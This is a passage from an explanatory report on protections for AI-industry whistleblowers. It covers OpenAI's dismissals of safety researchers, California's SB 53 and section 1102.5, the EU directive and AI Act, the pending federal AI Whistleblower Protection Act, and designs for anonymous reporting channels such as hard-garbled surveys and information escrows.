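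When a change comes long after a disclosure or critique, it may have other causes. OpenAI expanded its reporting policy in January 2026 after AIWI and other experts had sent it a detailed critique of the earlier version, but SB 53 took effect the same month. AIWI also credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, but acknowledges in the same announcement that the direct link is unknown. It says more firmly that testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who disclosed internal documents, directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission had proposed that law the year before she went public, so she could have influenced only its later stages.

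Official inquiries are easier to trace, because officials usually say what prompted them. House Democrats named Balesni, Korbak and Wang in an October 2026 letter to OpenAI, so the dismissals clearly prompted at least some of their questions. In August 2025 journalists published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. An inquiry shows only that a disclosure got officials' attention, and it may not change how a company behaves.

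#### Tighter rules and dissolved teams

Companies may respond to disclosures by guarding information more closely. In February 2026, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with those records and identify who had seen the information. The tool could catch someone selling secrets as well as someone exposing a danger.

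OpenAI's wider security drive has other plausible causes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had warned leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that outsiders could obtain its technology too easily. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The article about Astra's design appeared in September, so the leak cannot have caused that move. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. This history makes Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning about spies look more reasonable. It also gives OpenAI a legitimate reason for tighter rules, whatever its reasons for dismissing the three researchers.

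It is harder to show that speaking out leads companies to break up safety teams. OpenAI dismantled its superalignment team around the time Leike resigned, but the neglect he had complained of could have caused both his resignation and the team's end. OpenAI also reorganised its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, without any public protest by the team's leaders. It moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said it had spread the team's work across several other teams and put governance under one committee. Since such changes also happen when nobody speaks out, a reorganisation after a public dispute is weak evidence of punishment.

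#### Recruitment and silence

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections work partly because companies fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talented people. Some individual moves fit this, such as Coxon's from OpenAI to Anthropic. But OpenAI grew from around 1,000 employees in May 2024, the month of the exit-papers scandal and Leike's resignation, to 3,000 a year later, so the scandal did not stop it from hiring. It may still have put off safety researchers in particular, but company-wide headcount would not show this, and OpenAI has not published figures that would.

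The effect on colleagues matters more for safety and is the hardest to observe. Balesni, Korbak and Wang wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that people still at the company feared raising safety concerns even internally. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but they are also the people frightened colleagues would be most likely to tell.

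Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's reply that highly critical debates about safety happen there every day, and that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Staff who don't know what the three researchers did wrong may find it hard to judge which mistakes the company would forgive. In October, thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, believed the company, or not wanted to discuss former colleagues in public.

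In the 2011 ethics survey, 46% of the workers who saw wrongdoing and did not report it gave fear of retaliation as a reason. To find out whether the October dismissals discouraged OpenAI staff from speaking up, someone would need to compare how many safety concerns staff raised, and how often they spoke to outside assessors, before and after 1 October. OpenAI probably has most of those records. A fall in reports could also mean fewer problems, so the company would need to ask staff anonymously whether they had kept a concern to themselves.

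## Legal protection for staff who report

American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a worker who reports a danger is protected only if a law forbids firing them for it. No general federal law does this for employees of private companies. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway and food workers, and the states have added their own rules.

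### The parts of a whistleblower law

Anyone drafting a whistleblower law has to answer seven questions:

1. Whom does it protect? Some laws cover only current employees, while others add former employees, contractors or contractors' staff.
2. What may they report? Most laws cover breaches of the law, and a few also cover dangers that break no law.
3. What must they believe? The usual test is a reasonable belief, meaning one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. A worker can therefore be wrong and still have protection.
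4. Whom may they tell? The usual recipients are managers and public authorities, and seldom journalists.
5. What counts as retaliation? Dismissal and demotion always do. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, would also include threats, lost training and reduced duties.
6. Who must prove what?
7. What does a worker who wins receive?

A worker must meet all of the first four conditions, so an engineer with excellent evidence can lose all protection by telling the wrong person.

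The burden of proof often decides a whistleblower's case, because the employer holds most of the records. The best American laws split this burden. The worker must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer partly for a safety report and partly for mishandling documents. The engineer can meet the first test even if the documents mattered more. The company then needs strong evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer over the documents alone, such as a record of dismissing others for similar mishandling.

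### Securities law

After an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 806 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. A worker who wins a retaliation claim can get the job back, with lost pay and interest.

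For years it was unclear which employees the law covered. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

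The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous to people who report to the SEC itself. It gives them twice their lost pay and offers them a share of large penalties. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. The average award was about $5 million, though a few enormous awards raise that figure.

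Like the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements, these laws help an AI engineer only when investors may have been deceived.

### California's general law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers a wide range of subjects, and LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. It protects employees who report their employer with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem.

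The burden of proof follows the two steps described above. Under a newer California law, SB 497, an employer that punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report is also presumed to have retaliated unless it rebuts that presumption.

Because section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, workers have a reason to describe dangers as future lawbreaking. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. He says co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.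 Neither company immediately commented. If the case goes to trial, a central question may be whether Kim was reporting violations of the law or predicting them.

### When a danger breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold give an example of a report that existing law might not protect. A company finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, it adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports this to a government agency in confidence.

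An employee has to decide before a disaster whether the company's behaviour is illegal, while a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits it afterwards. Courts can take years to settle such questions about a new technology. The music-sharing service Napster started in 1999, and the Supreme Court was still deciding the legality of similar services in 2005.

Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who discloses secret test results to report a danger that isn't illegal could be fired and sued.

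SB 53 has narrowed this gap indirectly. It requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so releasing a model in breach of the framework is now illegal. Any employee can report such a breach under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right for staff outside its own narrow protections. A company can still limit what staff may report by promising little in its framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might not help in Bullock and Arnold's example either, because the part about risk covers only catastrophic risk, and tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

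California's lawsuit against OpenAI could narrow the gap further. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government about OpenAI's test environment before the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment was itself illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times. If a court agrees, an engineer who gives a similar warning will be reporting a violation. Even before a ruling, an engineer who believes such testing is illegal can point out that the attorney general agrees.

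A simpler solution is to protect reports of danger directly. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has long covered government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois and New York have similar rules for private-sector employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before protecting a federal employee under this standard, but the danger must be specific. A general fear that superintelligence will end badly, such as Coxon's, would probably not qualify.

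### What SB 53 added for safety staff

California's SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. Since January 2026, these narrow provisions have protected some reports of danger at frontier developers, even when the company has broken no law.

California's *Labor Code section 1107* protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies. A security engineer who guards model weights probably does too, because this part of the law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. An engineer who works on pre-training and happens to see an alarming result probably doesn't qualify, and contractors and outside assessors certainly don't. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compares the California law with the federal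 bill, notes that it is unclear which employees fit the description.

Second, the danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 narrowly defines it, so severity alone is not enough. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. Such attacks could kill hundreds of people, but the weapons part of the definition mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

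The definition also leaves out risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

Covered employees can also report any breach of SB 53's publication and safety duties. They may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, although it receives companies' incident reports. An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous situation to that office might therefore have no protection.

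#### The internal channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporting employee on the investigation every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard, so an employee who reports an honest but unreasonable belief through the channel can be left without that protection if the company identifies them.

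In court, the employee and the company bear the same two-step burden of proof as under section 1102.5, but the new sections don't include the 90-day presumption. A safety researcher fired the day after reporting a danger therefore has a harder case if the danger involves no violation of the law.

A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. Such an order could matter more than money to a researcher who would otherwise lose access to the evidence. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. But SB 53's $1 million civil penalty applies to failures in publication, reporting and compliance with the framework, not to retaliation.

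Each year from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from the public records law. The summary covers only reports under the new sections, so it won't show how many other AI workers used section 1102.5.

#### Critics and drafters

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments weakened safeguards and left fewer people eligible for protection. The earlier draft that LawAI reviewed covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI thought close to ideal. The final law omits all three groups.

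"Illusion" is still too strong a word, because other changes made the law better for staff. The draft required a risk to more than 100 people, while the final law requires a risk to more than 50. LawAI had also warned that a ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting might not cover individual non-disclosure agreements, and the final version added a ban on contracts that prevent reporting.

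In SB 53's findings, lawmakers called whistleblower protection a key instrument of transparency and said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They kept employees' reports out of public records, saying the information could threaten public safety. They did not explain why only safety staff should qualify. LawAI thought the draft was meant to minimise controversy, a reasonable aim after the governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

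A broad law could let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. This is the best argument for a narrow law, but it mainly supports limiting who may receive a report, since a contractor who tells the Attorney General in confidence gives nothing to a competitor.

### The European Union

European law protects more kinds of people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and board members who learn of a breach through their work. It also protects people who help them report it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of the Act.

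The European Commission's AI Office opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Staff and others with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send encrypted reports, anonymously or by name, in any official EU language. They can also receive replies and answer further questions. For the first eight months, however, the directive protected people who used the tool only if the problem they reported also broke another law it covered, such as product safety or data protection rules.

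A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. The directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to respond. The burden of proof favours the worker more than in California. Once workers show that they reported and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on proper grounds.

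The directive can even protect a worker who goes to the press. This applies if the worker reported to an authority that didn't take appropriate action in time, if the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if an authority is likely to retaliate, hide evidence or otherwise fail to deal with the problem.

The directive still requires a breach, but this excludes fewer dangers than it would in the United States. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach.

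Each member state has written the directive into its own law, so the remedies vary, but where the employee works matters even more. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but would probably have no European protection against an American employer. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 wouldn't help much either, since the only outside recipients they list are California's Attorney General and federal authorities.

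### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) (S.1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a House version, H.R.3460. The sponsors say restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office.

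The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including those outside frontier developers. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" when AI poses a specific and serious threat to national security or to people's health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Workers could report to Congress, the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or someone with authority inside the company.

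The first step in the burden of proof would be the same as in California. Workers who won could get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. They would normally have six years to act, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force disputes into arbitration. The bill offers no rewards like those the SEC pays.

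#### Suggested amendments

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but propose several changes. They wrote for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, and both groups campaign for stronger protection. Their most persuasive objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". A worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could call almost any response appropriate. The wording spares companies from complaints about dangers they have already fixed, but an engineer who sees one dangerous test result often can't know what senior managers have done about it.

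The proposal would also protect outside assessors, by covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The bill might not protect METR's staff inside Anthropic if they reported Anthropic to the government, because they work for METR, which is neither Anthropic's employee nor clearly its contractor. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Lawson* gives the proposal some support, because the people best placed to notice a problem may work for a different organisation.

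Another weakness is that the bill provides for double back pay without specifying whether that includes equity. Anthropic's engineers have a median pay of about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44–57% of it is equity. If half were equity, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $557,000 before interest if a court doubled only the cash, or about $1.1 million if it doubled everything. The lower amount would only replace a normal year's pay. Unless lawmakers settle the question, engineers will have to decide whether to report without knowing which amount applies.

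Other amendments would:

- cover breaches of state AI laws, including SB 53;
- protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal;
- add California's 90-day presumption and orders to stop retaliation during a case;
- let foreign staff stay and work while a complaint is pending;
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.

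The proposal to protect some disclosures to the public is more contentious. It would apply when official channels had failed or would be futile, or when danger was imminent. Ganz and Koch, who contributed to the proposals, published their own guide the same month and advised against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Their caution may be politically sensible, since the bill has attracted support from both parties partly because, as Bullock and Arnold note, it keeps trade secrets within companies and government.

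#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. But Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action after the referral. That month, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

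In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It had not become law by early December. The defence bill was also unfinished, and it was unclear whether the final text would include the whistleblower amendment. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defence bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

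If the protections do not become law through either bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Democratic control need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, though Grassley will no longer be in the majority.

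Obernolte hopes to combine other AI proposals, including the Frontier Act, into one bill. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), this package would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. The whistleblower bill covers reports of federal violations, so it would cover reports that a company had broken those rules. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without passing whistleblower protections, California's safety staff could lose their current rights.

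### Three reports under five sets of rules

The table compares three workers under the laws described above. It assumes that the European workers are employed in the EU and that Congress passes the federal bill without amendments.

| Law | An engineer tells the press that a model is sentient | A safety researcher tells a regulator about a hidden test result | A contractor tells an outside assessor about a danger |
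|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | No | Yes, if the regulator is the SEC and the researcher reasonably believes the company misled investors | Probably not |
| Section 1102.5 | No | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe that hiding the result broke a law | Almost certainly not |
| Sections 1107 to 1107.2 | No | Yes, if the researcher tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | No |
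| EU directive and AI Act | Almost certainly not | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe that hiding the result breached the AI Act | Only if the assessor runs the company's reporting channel or the conditions for going public apply |
| Federal bill | No | Probably, if the result reveals a serious danger that the company has mishandled | Probably not |

American law covers neither the subject of the engineer's report nor its recipient. Changing the recipient would not be enough. Lemoine also spoke to someone at the House Judiciary Committee, and the federal bill would protect reports to Congress, but his claim that LaMDA had feelings described neither a breach of federal law nor a danger to the public. Lawmakers would have to decide that a model's welfare matters before they could protect people who report harm to it.

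The safety researcher has the strongest case, particularly in California. If a hidden result contradicts a system card or a safety framework, the researcher can identify the published statement that was false.

The contractor's main problem is that none of the American laws clearly lists outside assessors as recipients of protected reports, even though OpenAI and Anthropic now invite them in to look for problems. Employees face this risk too, since Balesni and Korbak both say that OpenAI objected to their contacts with outsiders. If they sued, those conversations would probably help their case less than their reports inside the company, such as Balesni's to a board member. Even with that report, Balesni would have to show that he was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk.

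A company can authorise its staff and contractors to speak to an assessor, but their protection then depends on the company's permission and on the company later agreeing with them about what it covered. Gitau and colleagues' amendments would protect assessors who report a company to the government, but would protect a worker who confides in an assessor only under the contested rules for public disclosure.

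## Designing a reporting channel that staff will use

Most whistleblower laws help staff only after an employer has retaliated. A well-designed reporting channel can protect them earlier, by making it hard for the employer to tell who reported. But it must also let the recipient act, and it should discourage false or mistaken reports, and these aims conflict. If a regulator checks an engineer's claim by asking the company for a particular test log, the company learns that someone on the testing team talked. If the regulator asks for nothing, the engineer is safe but the problem continues. Full anonymity protects liars as well as honest reporters, because nobody can question them.

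### Inquiries that nobody prompted

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing as a game between an authority, a possible wrongdoer and someone who sees what the wrongdoer does. In an AI company these might be a regulator, an executive and an engineer. The executive can threaten to retaliate against the engineer if the regulator steps in. If the regulator acts on every report and never otherwise, the executive knows that the engineer talked whenever it steps in. If the threat keeps the engineer silent, the executive never has to carry it out. A regulator that responds too readily to reports may therefore stop receiving them.

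The regulator can weaken the threat by sometimes opening an inquiry without a report. Suppose that a report arrives in 5% of months and always triggers an inquiry, and that the regulator also opens one in 20% of the other months. The share of months with an inquiry is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24

The chance that a report prompted an inquiry is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%, instead of 100%. An executive who punishes the engineer after every inquiry will now often punish someone who said nothing, and so has more to lose by carrying out the threat. The engineer also has less reason to stay silent, since silence no longer guarantees safety.

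The regulator has to open many extra inquiries. In this example, 19 out of every 24 begin without a report, and each of these takes up staff time and may put innocent people under suspicion. If the regulator opened inquiries in half of the months without a report, the share prompted by a report would fall from 21% to just under 10%, but there would be more than nine unprompted inquiries for each prompted one. Some of the unprompted inquiries might uncover problems that nobody had reported.

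The 21% figure also holds only if the executive has no other clues. If the regulator asks about an unpublished test that only three people saw, its unprompted inquiries do little to protect those three unless the inquiries are similarly detailed. Routine inspections make a report easier to hide, because an inspector who samples test logs every month can include the one an engineer mentioned. The European Commission could do this because it can evaluate models itself. California would find it harder because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect.

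*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using in-person visits to let staff report secretly on whether countries are keeping agreements on AI. Developers would regularly send all their relevant staff to a building secured by the inspectors. Every visit would be the same length, so nobody could tell from the visits who had reported something. Outside assessors could do the same at an AI company by interviewing every member of a team for the same amount of time.

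The same proposal limits what staff may reveal. They could describe a violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. They could also read their employer's official declarations on a supervised computer and say whether these matched what they knew. The inspectors would learn that a declaration was false without seeing the secrets in it.

### Surveys with built-in deniability

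A similar method has worked in a real workplace. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, asking whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded 20% of "no" answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a leaked complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it. Economists call this method "hard garbling".

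Compared with direct questions, hard garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, from 9.9% of workers. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8%, and reports of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5%. These figures count only the complaints that workers meant to make, which researchers can estimate because they know how many answers the survey switched. If 26% of the recorded answers are complaints, for example, the share of workers who really complained is:

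(0.26 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 7.5%

Boudreau and colleagues also tried leaving out the names of workers' teams and having interviewers chat with workers first, but neither significantly increased reporting. Deniability therefore seems to have increased reporting more than a modest gain in anonymity did. The researchers could not observe the harassment, so they cannot prove that the extra complaints were true. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which hard garbling also drew out more information than direct questions, though false accusations caused a small, persistent bias.

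An AI company or a regulator could use this method to ask staff whether a manager had ever told them to leave out a bad test result. The answers would show how common the problem was, but they would be poor grounds for acting against any one manager, since only about 29% of the recorded complaints in the example above are real. Engineers would still need another channel to describe a specific danger.

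### Holding reports until someone else comes forward

Some people stay silent because they don't want to be the first, or only, accuser. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose letting them deposit a report with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until someone else deposits a matching one. The intermediary then sends both to the authorities. They developed the idea mainly for reporting sexual harassment at universities but also apply it to whistleblowing.

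An escrow can make reports more credible as well as safer. When an accusation is public, later accusers may be copying it. People who deposit reports in an escrow don't know whether anyone else already has, so unless they have colluded, similar details in two reports are good evidence that both people are telling the truth.

The main drawback is that a report may never be matched. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let people withdraw and complain alone at any time. Some who would have complained openly might still use the escrow instead, and their reports could be held there while the wrongdoing continued. The intermediary also has to decide which reports match. If an engineer reports that a manager falsified a safety test and a colleague reports that the same manager is careless with paperwork, forwarding both leaves the engineer almost as exposed as reporting alone would.

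Ayres and Unkovic expect escrows to work best when several people are likely to know about the wrongdoing, which is a problem for small AI teams. The table assumes that each engineer who knows of a problem has a 5% chance of reporting it directly and a 20% chance of depositing a report in an escrow, and that engineers decide independently.

| Engineers who know | Chance that at least one reports directly | Chance that at least two use the escrow |
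|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 93% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how much the escrow's effect depends on the size of the group. It helps a great deal with 20 engineers, barely matters with five, and with two makes a report less likely to reach anyone. In a small team, it is also easier to guess who reported once the intermediary releases a match.

In teams of clothing workers where at least one person had suffered physical harassment, Boudreau and colleagues estimated only a 14% chance that a second had too. For sexual harassment the chance was 8%. A rule requiring two victims would have missed most cases. AI safety problems may be less isolated, since a whole team can see the same failed test, but companies often restrict their most sensitive projects to a few people. An AI escrow would also need a way to handle urgent reports. For instance,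 an engineer could instruct the intermediary to forward the report without waiting for a second one if the company scheduled a launch.

### What 30 whistleblowers had in common

These designs mostly assume that fear keeps people quiet. Beri and Baker looked for evidence of what motivated real whistleblowers, to advise governments on an office that would receive and investigate tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the motives. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range.

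At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, but at least a third also had a grudge. An investigator who dismissed every report from an aggrieved employee would have missed many important ones. Money played a part in 27% of cases.

Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases and social pressure in at least 47%. At least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report. An authority could protect reporters by weakening the link between reports and inquiries. Ignoring some reports would do this, but it would confirm the whistleblowers' doubt. Opening some inquiries without a report would also weaken the link, without confirming that doubt.

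Employers retaliated in 57–67% of 30 whistleblowing cases. Whistleblowing hurt the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty that results from their report.
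2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out the expected gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection when someone threatens violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with good cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
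8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider adding an advice service for people who are unsure whether to report.

Most of this is sensible, but the 30 cases can't show that it would work, because they all involve people who reported successfully. If 43% of these people feared retaliation, the figure among those who stayed silent could be 45% or 95%, and without it we can't tell how much fear deters people from reporting. The lists also overrepresent famous cases, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. By contrast, 37% of the employees who exposed corporate frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study hid their identity.

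The sample is also small. Even if Beri and Baker had drawn it from all whistleblowers, retaliation in 17 of 30 cases would be consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 73%.

### Rewards and false reports

Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mostly on other research, because only four people in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them. They cite a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, which found that in experiments financial rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether money weakens moral motives.

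Field evidence also favours rewards. Dey and colleagues found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The government joined a larger share of these lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, those shares should have fallen.

Rewards can still bring in more reports than an office can handle. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been true but too vague to use, about matters outside the SEC's powers, or still under investigation. Someone has to read every tip, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 staff for this work, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips each per year.

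False reports do the most damage when they get innocent companies fined, because this weakens the incentive to obey the rules. Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 30% chance of paying a $100 million fine, and one that obeys has a 1% chance. Obeying then saves $29 million on average. If rewards for whistleblowers raised these chances to 40% and 15%, the authority would catch more offenders, but obeying would save only $25 million. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation, which would remove most of the incentive to invent one.

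The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Under SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same rule would pay at most $300,000 per violation. That is less than seven months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, who might be giving up a career at frontier companies. To address this, Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI whistleblowers unless penalties are large enough. They would keep the reward below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

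Higher penalties can also make reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model an offender with several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the gain from the crime, each person's decision to report depends more on whether they expect others to. In the extreme case, the reports reveal almost nothing about whether a crime took place, and crime becomes likely. This is a greater concern for accusations that rest on one person's word, such as that a manager made a threat in private, than for those that investigators can check in a company's files, such as that a test result was hidden.

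### Advice before a report

Engineers may also stay silent because they aren't sure that what they have seen is wrong. They could ask someone outside the company, but that can breach a confidentiality agreement, and American whistleblower laws probably wouldn't protect the conversation. In December 2024, OAISIS (2024) announced Third Opinion, a service to help people in this position. AIWI now offers it.

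According to AIWI's *Third Opinion* page, a worker submits a question through a tool based on Tor, which hides where a message comes from. AIWI and the worker choose independent experts together. AIWI then contacts the experts and runs an anonymous exchange of questions and answers.

The worker has to phrase the question so that it reveals neither confidential information nor the employer's identity. *Launching Third Opinion* gives an example based on OpenAI's exit papers. An employee could have asked which non-disparagement terms were normal in Silicon Valley and which would be unacceptable or illegal in an exit agreement. A lawyer could have answered without seeing OpenAI's contract, and the employee would have learned that the threat to vested equity was highly unusual.

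The service can also spare a company from a mistaken leak by someone who only wanted to know whether a worry was justified. It works less well for technical problems. An engineer can ask in general terms how often a model should fail a certain kind of test, but the answer may depend on details of the model that would identify the company. If the engineer leaves those details out, the experts may wrongly reassure them.

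Advice could also help engineers qualify for legal protection. Many whistleblower laws protect only people with reasonable grounds for their belief, and an engineer who had first consulted an independent expert could show such grounds more easily. The advice service that Beri and Baker propose would help people judge whether their grounds were reasonable before they reported.

### What the recipient needs to know

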